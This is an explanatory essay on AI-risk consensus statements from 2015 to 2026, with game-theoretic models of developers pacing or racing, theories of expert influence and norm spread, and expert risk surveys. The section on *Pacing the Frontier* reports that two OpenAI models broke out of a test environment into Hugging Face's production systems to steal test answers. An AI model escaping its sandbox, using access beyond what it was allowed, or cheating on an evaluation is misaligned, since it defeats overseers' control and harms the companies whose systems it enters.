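# Expert Consensus, Public Pressure and the Norms of AI Development

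## What have AI experts said together about the risk, and what did they ask for?

Since 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have signed several consensus statements about the dangers of the systems they study and build. A consensus statement is a short public document that many experts sign to show that they agree on a danger, a remedy or both. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed one in 2023 that warned of human extinction, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed one of their own in 2026. The signers hope to influence what governments require and what companies build.

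Most of the requests concern frontier developers, the small group of companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. In 2026 these include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Governments can bind these companies by law. The companies may also follow a development norm, a shared expectation about how developers should build, test or release AI, because others expect it and not only because a law requires it. Signers have proposed both moratoriums and pacing. A moratorium is an agreed stop to a kind of research or development, usually for a limited time or until some condition is met. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance across all leading developers, without necessarily stopping.

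"AI risk" covers several dangers in these texts. The simplest is misuse, where someone uses a capable system to cause harm. Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the example of researchers who, in 2022, got a drug-design model to generate new biochemical weapons. Another is loss of control, where developers build a system that behaves in ways they did not intend and find that they cannot correct or stop it. Some signers believe that this could lead to human extinction if the system is much more capable than the people trying to contain it.

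### Six statements, 2015 to 2026

Two American non-profits organised five of the six main statements. The Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, organised *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) and *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023). Employees of AI companies produced the sixth, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Signature counts mean little without a date because they keep rising after release. The usual figure for the *Statement on AI Risk*, more than 350 names, is a first-day count from Roose's (2023) New York Times article, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

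| Release | Statement | Issued by | Signatories | Request | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Research letter | Future of Life Institute | 11,251 by 2026: AI professors, company researchers, public figures | More research on making AI "robust and beneficial" | AI researchers |
| 22 March 2023 | Pause letter | Future of Life Institute | 31,810 by August 2026: professors, executives, members of the public | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | All AI laboratories; governments if the laboratories do not act quickly |
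| 30 May 2023 | Extinction statement | Center for AI Safety | More than 350 on the first day: company heads, AI researchers, engineers | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | Nobody in particular |
| 22 October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | Future of Life Institute | 71,390 by 26 July 2026: scientists, politicians, clergy, artists, members of the public | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody in particular |
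| 4 March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Future of Life Institute and a coalition | 908 people and 313 organisations by 5 December 2026: unions, faith groups, campaigners, some AI researchers | 33 principles, from off-switches to criminal liability | AI companies and lawmakers, by implication |
| 28 July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Employees of AI companies | 1,171 on 29 July 2026: researchers, engineers, executives | Support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | The US government |

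The research letter came out of a conference in Puerto Rico in the first days of 2015. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who helped to found the institute, wanted common ground between researchers who feared future AI and researchers who thought the press was maligning their field. The wording suits that purpose, as the drafters called the end of disease and poverty conceivable, mentioned "potential pitfalls" without listing any, and recommended more work on getting AI systems to do what people want. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre whose founders signed, reports over 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers on 11 January. By the time *AI Magazine* reprinted *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that year, nearly 7,000 people had signed. Early signatories from industry included all three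 founders of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Geoffrey Hinton of Google and the University of Toronto. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia signed later. Signing did not require any of them to change anything at their own companies.

Eight years later, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the same institute asked for much more. In its pause letter, it described laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and complained that nobody was planning with the care called for in the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles. It quoted OpenAI's view that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had arrived. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and independent experts would audit compliance. If the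 laboratories could not quickly agree to pause, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The letter's long list of proposals for lawmakers included new regulatory agencies, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic media and liability for harm.

Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers first saw it when they were asked to sign. The letter did not call for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of products already on the market. The institute suggested the amount of computation used in a training run as a workable test of whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4". By 31 March it counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signers. The early list was unreliable because the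 text had leaked before the institute was ready to check names, and pranksters added people who had never signed. Some genuine signers said publicly that they only partly agreed with the letter.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement, a single sentence of 22 words. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to Roose, the organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the large laboratories, where staff added their names. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed. So did professors at Chinese universities, a member of the US Congress and specialists in pandemics, climate and nuclear technology, but no leader of Meta did. The Center for AI Safety's *AI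 Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes how the organisers confirmed each signer by email or personal contact, which avoided the forged names that had appeared in March.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that was also short but made a demand. Its signers want a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The statement includes no test for either condition and names no body to judge them. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which its website now dates to March 2026, quotes Russell denying that this is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense".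 Russell sees it as a requirement that developers take adequate safety measures first. But a stop that lasts until stated conditions hold is a moratorium by most definitions, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* used that word in its heading for the news.

The same newsletter described the signers as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signers on the first day, including Hinton, Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. Thousands of members of the public followed, but any total is approximate. In the summer of 2026, the statement's own site showed 71,390 names, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's general page of open letters showed 134,015.

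*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* is the longest of the six. A coalition wrote it over several workshops, ratified it in New Orleans in January 2026 and launched it publicly in March. Its 33 principles repeat the prohibition on superintelligence almost word for word. They would also ban systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, require tests of chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thinking, make some executives criminally liable for catastrophic harm, and bar AI companies from undue influence over the rules that govern them. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, lists among the backers the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the DeepMind founders who had signed in 2015, is also a signer.

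*Pacing the Frontier* followed within weeks of a security breach. OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research itself, and that capabilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They want industry, governments and society to have the option of buying time. The list grew daily, from 1,134 signers on launch day (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington*) to 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Of the first 1,134, 867 were named and 267 were anonymous, according to a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

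### Breadth against commitment

People who disagree about remedies can still sign a joint statement that only describes a danger. Adding a remedy commits signers to more, and people who dislike the remedy, or would have to carry it out, tend not to sign.

The first of the two 2023 statements was a letter calling for a pause, and the second was a single sentence about AI's dangers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that he had avoided "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" in the second because it would dilute the message. He wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. Altman had criticized the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023) pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* that he then signed the second statement, which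 had less nuance and no pause. Bengio and Russell signed both statements, while Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed only the first.

The pause letter's 31,810 signatures and the few hundred on the shorter May statement are hardly comparable, because anyone online could sign the letter, while the Center for AI Safety published only names above a certain standing. The May statement gained signers the letter had missed, above all the heads of the companies that would have had to pause. Some of these new signatures may owe as much to circumstances as to the wording. Until he left Google, in the weeks between the two statements, Hinton had been holding back from criticising any company. The organisers of the second statement also took it to the laboratories before release.

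But Meyer argued that the missing detail was probably what attracted the executives, since the sentence advertised the power of their technology without limiting their future options. The linguist Emily Bender objected to talk of runaway machines when companies were already doing real harm in the name of AI. The pause letter had drawn much the same criticism, even though it cited one of Bender's papers as evidence of risk, so leaving out the remedy did not satisfy these critics. On policy, Hendrycks said he hoped the sentence would prompt others to think about measures that could reduce the risk.

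The later statements suggest that brevity helps people from rival camps sign together, while a prohibition keeps away those it would bind. The superintelligence statement is about as short as the extinction statement but contains a prohibition. Its signers came from across American politics and several religions, yet *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, an online reference page, found no leader of an AI company among them in October 2025. The institute itself listed a few executives, such as Emad Mostaque, formerly of Stability AI, but nobody in charge of a frontier developer.

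To hold its coalition together behind 33 principles, Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), the version ratified in New Orleans, states just above them that signatories agree with their "spirit". The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, used the same word and attached its own statement with eight further demands, including stronger bargaining rights and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer supports any particular principle.

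### From outside critics to company staff

Company researchers signed readily in 2015, when the request was for more research, but few from the leading laboratories signed the pause letter. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed its superintelligence statement, though their chief executives had not. *Pacing the Frontier* is a statement by company employees alone. Its senior signers include Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces its response.

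Some of this movement comes from people changing jobs. Anca Dragan and Dawn Song signed the extinction statement as professors at Berkeley. Three years later both signed *Pacing the Frontier* as vice presidents, Dragan at Google and Song at Meta. Hinton had moved the other way, leaving Google so that he could speak freely. Outside critics also kept speaking out while the insiders organised. The coalitions of October 2025 and March 2026 extended well beyond the research community and asked for more than the employees did.

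The requests changed along with the signers. In March 2023, the signers wanted laboratories to immediately and voluntarily stop work above a stated level of capability, for a stated minimum time. The employees who signed in 2026 set no threshold, date or duration. They asked the US government to help build "technical and governance tools" so that a slowdown is possible if one becomes necessary. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers and found that "they don't want a pause" but do want to be able to slow down later, with backing from a third party.

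Their reason is competition. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that insiders think a slowdown may be necessary but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. The Future of Life Institute had already written in 2023 that the laboratories would probably like a pause but felt pressure to keep going. That was an outsider's guess, but by 2026 the companies' own staff were endorsing it by name. The experts Nolan interviewed concluded that companies need a neutral, government-backed arrangement that can verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at the same time.

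The signers did not specify which tools they had in mind, who would decide to use them, or on what evidence. Their personal comments show how much people who signed the same sentence can disagree. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and wants the companies to coordinate to slow it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, would like laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

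Schulman also gave a reason for signing that has little to do with the request itself: the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. The organisers of the extinction statement and the superintelligence statement had used the same term in their preambles. Both groups wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures shared the signers' view, including people who had until then voiced their concern only in private, as Hendrycks said of researchers in 2023.

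## How could a shared view change what a developer does?

Because a consensus statement is not binding, it can affect a training run or a product release only by changing what someone with authority decides. It might do that in four ways. Lawmakers and regulators may write rules the developer has to obey. Customers, voters and employees may respond to a choice in ways that hurt the company. Rival developers may start to expect restraint from one another. And the executives and senior researchers who make the decisions may change their minds about the danger.

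Law and outside pressure change what a company gains or loses from a choice. Expectations among rivals change its forecast of what they will do, and private beliefs change how dangerous it thinks the choice is. A small example from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, includes all of these effects and helps identify when a statement should make no difference.

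### Pacing or racing

Suppose two developers each decide, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to pace or to race. If both pace, each earns 6 units of whatever it values. If only one races, it takes most of the market and earns 10, while its rival earns 1. If both race, they compete away part of the gain and earn 4 each. Racing also creates a chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 100 units, even one that paced. That chance is q when one developer races and p when both do. Each developer's average loss is the chance multiplied by 100, so a q of 2% means an average loss of 2 units.

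| Outcome for a developer | Formula | q = 2%, p = 3% | q = 5%, p = 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pace | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races, the rival paces | 10 − 100q | 8 | 5 |
| It paces, the rival races | 1 − 100q | −1 | −4 |
| Both race | 4 − 100p | 1 | −2 |

At the lower risks, a developer whose rival paces earns 8 by racing and 6 by pacing. If the rival races, the developer earns 1 by racing and loses 1 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 6 each by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Reassuring a developer about its rival doesn't help here, because it would race even if it were certain that the rival would pace.

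At the higher risks, a developer does best by doing what its rival does. It gets 6 instead of 5 by pacing when its rival paces, and loses 2 instead of 4 by racing when its rival races. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint only if the other side shows it too. The outcomes where both pace and where both race are stable, because neither developer gains by switching alone.

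A developer's choice then depends on the probability, x, that it thinks its rival will pace. Pacing earns 6 with probability x and loses 4 otherwise, an average of 6x − 4(1 − x), or 10x − 4. Racing earns 5 with probability x and loses 2 otherwise, an average of 7x − 2. Pacing is at least as good when 10x − 4 ≥ 7x − 2, which requires x to be at least 2/3. A developer that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to pace will therefore race.

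The boundary between the two games is at q = 4%, where racing against a pacing rival earns exactly 6. Above that, a developer needs less trust to pace as the risks rise. With q at 8% and p at 9%, for instance, x only has to reach 1/3. If a second racer adds more than 3 percentage points to the risk, pacing becomes the better reply even to a rival that races.

The figures are invented, and the assumptions are strong: the developers are equally powerful, agree about the risks, choose only once, care only about their own average result and run no risk if both pace. Real developers choose repeatedly and react to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied a game in which two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits grows as the leading firm gets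 further ahead of safety research.

Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern in their model. When the danger is low, racing is stable but pacing, or lasting joint restraint, is not. In a middle range both are stable, and when the danger is high only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide its internal systems for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The firms in the model care only about profit, and firms that also counted the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

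Researchers disagree about which of these games the AI industry is playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the prisoner's dilemma as a central part of the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks), but argues that racing is not in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) concludes instead that the only stable outcome is for everyone to accelerate, even when they all take catastrophic risk into account. Falling behind looks like a certain and immediate loss, while a catastrophe looks uncertain and distant.

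The same numbers can illustrate that argument. A developer that accepts the higher risk estimates, but counts the disaster as a loss of 60 because it may be years away, will race whatever its rival does. So experts could persuade a developer that the probability is 5% and still not change its decision.

### Raising the estimate, and making it common knowledge

A statement can affect this game in two ways. First, it can raise the developers' estimates of the risk. If q rises from 2% to 5% and p from 3% to 6%, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game, and joint restraint becomes possible.

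Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make a similar argument about states that must choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. They fix the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and vary how much harm each state believes a loss of control would do. When states expect little harm, closely matched ones race. When they expect more, both would accept a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it. When they expect very great harm, each pauses for its own sake. Roussel and colleagues cite the 2023 pause letter, the extinction statement and opinion polls as signs that the perceived harm is rising. This evidence is indirect, because none of it measures what heads of government believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

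Warnings may also make the prize look bigger, because saying that a technology could end civilisation implies that it is extremely powerful. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 10 to 12, a developer facing a 5% risk earns 7 by racing against a pacing rival, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Roussel and colleagues find a related effect in their model, where greater certainty that superintelligence is possible encourages states to race.

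A shared view can also create common knowledge. Suppose both developers privately hold the higher estimates, but each thinks there is only an even chance that its rival does. A rival with the lower estimates would race regardless, so the probability that the rival paces is at most 1/2. That is below the 2/3 needed to make pacing worthwhile, so both developers race. Each ends up with −2, even though they agree about the danger and would both prefer to pace.

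The developers could still race even if each learned privately what the other believes. Developer A might know that B is worried, but suspect that B does not know that A is worried too. A would then expect B to race as a precaution, and would race itself. The same problem can arise if A is unsure whether B knows that A knows. A public statement that each has watched the other sign removes all of these doubts, which a series of confidential conversations might not do. Schulman gave common knowledge as a reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, and a game theorist would expect this kind of effect from such a statement.

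But common knowledge of the danger does not let a developer predict what its rival will do. Even when everybody knows that everybody is worried, both developers racing is still a stable outcome. To change that outcome, a statement has to change what developers expect each other to do, which is difficult if it does not describe any conduct. The extinction statement made its signers' concern public without giving them a shared idea of what pacing would involve.

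Signing a call for restraint is also easy, even for a developer that intends to race. At the higher risks, such a developer does far better if its rival paces, earning 5 instead of losing 2, so it has good reason to sign and hope the rival believes it. A sensible rival will give the signature less weight and look for something harder to fake, such as a delayed release or access for outside inspectors.

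### From expert advice to rules and costs

Law can work even without trust. In the game, any penalty above 2 units for racing makes pacing the better choice at both levels of risk, whatever the rival does. A penalty of 1 still helps at the higher risks, where it reduces the trust a developer needs from 2/3 to 1/3, but it changes nothing at the lower risks. The penalty could be a fine, but it could also be a lost customer or the resignation of a researcher who is hard to replace.

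The best-known theory of how experts get rules written comes from the study of international relations. Haas (1992) describes "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence and a policy project. These communities matter most when officials face a technical problem they do not understand, particularly after a crisis or a failed policy. The officials ask for advice, and the experts define the problem and propose measures. Some experts then take posts in the agencies that deal with the problem, which makes their influence last.

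In this account, experts who agree also need positions from which to apply their shared view, and the distribution of power among and within states limits what they can achieve. Haas also notes that earlier research had not explained how governments come to accept conclusions that conflict with what they see as their interests.

Large groups of signers only partly fit the definition. The people who signed the extinction statement shared a concern but not a policy project, since the text proposed no remedies. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* proposes many policies, but most of its backers are not AI experts. A smaller group with an agreed proposal and seats on the right committees might achieve more than either.

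In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) was more optimistic and argued that AI researchers did form an epistemic community. Belfield took from the political scientist Mai'a Davis Cross five conditions under which experts tend to be persuasive: the issue is uncertain and prominent; the experts have access to decision-makers; they can point to respected data and to goals that suit existing institutions; they get involved early, while the matter is still technical; and they are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought that AI researchers broadly met these conditions in 2020, but that their opportunity to persuade could shrink as the subject became more political. By October 2025, the signatories of a statement on superintelligence included princes and broadcasters, so the technical phase is presumably over.

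It is hard to say how often experts succeed. Cross (2013) complained in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on these communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists and at single cases. If researchers choose cases because the experts in them were influential, they learn how influence works but not how often experts fail.

Belfield also considered AI researchers as workers, whose influence depends on their bargaining power, the ability to make an employer worse off if it refuses to agree. Belfield thought AI specialists had a lot of it because demand for them was high and supply was limited. But they can use it only by acting together, which requires enough of them to speak up.

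### Why staff may stay silent

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) explains how a group can fail to act even when many of its members want to. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will join in. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, where the chance of arrest falls as the crowd grows.

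Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 then joins. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins because everyone else needs to see at least two rioters. This change raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

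Granovetter wrote the process as r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), where r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t and F(r(t)) is the share whose thresholds are at or below r(t). The crowd stops growing when r(t) and F(r(t)) are equal. Outsiders would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. Granovetter therefore called it "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes".

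The 100 people could also be researchers at a frontier developer deciding whether to criticise its pace in public. Someone who is one of two critics could miss a promotion or lose their job, while someone who is one of several hundred is much safer. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and a junior researcher probably has a higher threshold than a co-founder. Silence at a company is therefore weak evidence that its staff are content. They might not be worried, or one more willing colleague might be enough to set off a large protest.

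Organisers can make it easier to sign a statement early. The employees' statement of July 2026 launched with over a thousand names already on it, some of them anonymous, so no one had to appear in public as the first signer. In a launch-day count by Andrew Trask, quoted by Zvi and based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, signers made up about 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. These shares may partly reflect how safe employees felt signing, not only how concerned they were. Anthropic's chief executive had signed, which must have made signing less risky for people who work there. The shares would also depend on where the organisers had asked for signatures.

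In Granovetter's model, people follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who occasionally act too early or fail to act when they should. They drew groups of 100 from a population with an average threshold of 25. Without such errors, about a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled. With a small amount of randomness, all of them reached it, because someone occasionally acted early and filled a gap in the thresholds. The effect was stronger in groups of 1,000, but groups of 10 remained unpredictable. If this carries over to AI, a workforce of thousands is more likely than a handful of company heads to keep going when no one is ready to speak second.

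Thresholds also affect how much evidence a long list of names provides about the risk. If the thousandth signer joined because 999 colleagues had already signed, that signature adds little independent evidence. An organiser who makes signing safe and easy will collect more names, but may learn less from each.

### When restraint becomes expected

Granovetter's crowd can act together without anyone changing their values. The development norms that safety campaigns want require more, because developers would have to treat some practice as the proper way to behave. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) describes how such expectations spread among governments. Campaigners first persuade a few states to adopt a norm. If enough do, the norm "cascades", meaning that others adopt it to gain legitimacy, fit in with their peers or be well thought of. Eventually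 governments take it for granted and stop discussing it.

Finnemore and Sikkink found that the tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to reach 20 states, then spread to about 48 more in the next 20 years. The campaign against land mines grew much faster, from 60 supporting states in May 1997 to 124 that December. Many other norms never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that scholars could neither explain why tipping happens nor predict it, so a cascade is much easier to identify afterwards than when it begins.

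It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are "critical", meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join, and each country that gave up its mines still made its own fields safer. Pacing depends more on others taking part. In the two-developer game, a gain of 6 becomes a loss of 4 if the rival races. Because there are only a few frontier developers, almost every one is critical, and a third of the industry would not be nearly enough.

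Norms about testing or publishing safety information should spread more easily, because a developer can follow them without relying as much on its rivals to do the same. Finnemore and Sikkink also report arguments that clear and specific norms are more effective than vague ones. For example, a rule to publish test results before every release is easier to copy than a promise to be careful, and violations are easier to detect.

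A norm can exist even while people are breaking it, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in how people justify their actions. When the United States explained why it had to keep land mines in South Korea, it accepted that using them required an explanation. Similarly, a developer that releases a model without a safety report and apologises for the delay acknowledges a norm it has not followed.

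### Telling influence from coincidence

The counterfactual effect of a statement is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second. Haas advises researchers studying expert influence to trace what the experts did, show where it reached decision-makers, look for other explanations, and compare periods and countries where the experts were active with those where they were not. This comparison is difficult for AI because there are few frontier developers and they all see the same statements. Four tests are useful in practice.

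Timing is the easiest evidence to check. A statement cannot have caused a decision that a company or government had already made, or the passage of a bill that was already on course to pass. But a decision made after a well-publicised letter is not necessarily a result of it, because most of what follows such a letter would have happened anyway.

A documented link is stronger evidence. It could be a law that cites the statement, an internal message, or an account by someone present when the decision was made. Such evidence can still mislead, since a company may credit public concern for a decision it made for commercial reasons, or deny a protest's influence to avoid encouraging more protests. Some influence will also leave no record. An executive who delays a model because rivals now seem likely to delay theirs has little reason to write that down, and US antitrust law gives some reason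 not to.

When a developer changes its behavior, there are often plausible explanations other than a shared view. OpenAI paused some model training in the same summer that its employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced the pause and that it was the first security breach to affect him "viscerally", Axios reported. This suggests that the incident changed his private beliefs. The breach may well have led more people to sign the statement too, in which case the statement and the pause had a common cause.

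The remaining test is whether the company or government changed its conduct in a way that required giving something up. A company can publish a policy and rewrite it a year later, or endorse a call for pacing while training its next model at full speed. It gives up money or position when it delays a profitable release, turns down a contract or lets inspectors see unreleased systems. A developer that intends to race has much less reason to do these things than to sign a letter.

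## How far do AI experts agree?

Experts who agree that AI might cause a disaster can still disagree about how likely it is or what to do about it. The evidence for agreement is strongest that a severe danger exists, weaker on how likely it is, and weakest on remedies that would slow developers down.

A petition is a poor measure of expert agreement because it records only the people who sign. More than 31,000 people signed the pause letter, but nobody knows how many read it and declined. A survey asks everyone on a list the same questions, so it can count those who disagree. Respondents can also answer in private, without first checking how many colleagues have spoken up. A survey's main weakness is that it misses the views of people who don't reply.

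### Is there a serious danger?

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran the best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in October 2023. The 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. More than half thought that six scenarios deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including misinformation, authoritarian control and rising inequality. Respondents also broadly agreed that research on reducing the risks of AI should have a higher priority. Signatories of the 2015 research letter had asked for much the same thing.

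*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey of the beliefs behind these answers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (10%) replied. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

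But 43% also agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. That is reasonable, since a researcher can think a risk is worth studying and still think other people exaggerate it. But it makes support for "concern" a poor guide to how many researchers would have signed the extinction statement.

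Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People in one saw AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can switch off if it misbehaves. People in the other expected advanced systems to behave more like agents and to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Overall, 35% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge.

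The least worried respondents also knew the least about safety research. Of the whole sample, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on, or knew only the name. Field concluded that safety researchers should start by explaining their basic concepts better. That may be right, but people who are already worried could also read more about safety, which would produce the same correlation. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, so their averages are based on around ten people at most, and most of them came from a fellowship programme to which Field belonged.

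### How likely is it?

Individual estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI range from almost 0 to almost 100%. Field cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. LeCun had signed the research letter in 2015, but the letter did not commit its signatories to any estimate.

Grace and colleagues asked researchers how likely they thought it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,321 who answered this version, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome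 as bad as extinction.

These answers date from 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in October 2025 that results were coming soon. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 2023 answers as its human baseline when it put the same question to 241 language models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that surveys over the past decade have shown a consistent shift towards earlier dates for human-level AI, so a researcher who dismissed the danger in 2023 because it seemed remote may well answer differently today.

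More recent estimates come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same group repeatedly. Besides experts, the panel includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the answers from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%.

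The panel gave much lower odds for a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, and at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Some forecasters thought smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act before one reached this size.

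The third recent source is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in up to three rounds between September and November 2025. The team, mainly from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, asked about 24 risks, from privacy to weapons, over the following five years. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming organisations and governments carry on as they are.

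| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | AI authors; 15% of those contacted | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, no time limit | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Standing panel of experts | More than 10% of people die within five years because of AI, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
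| The same | The same | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
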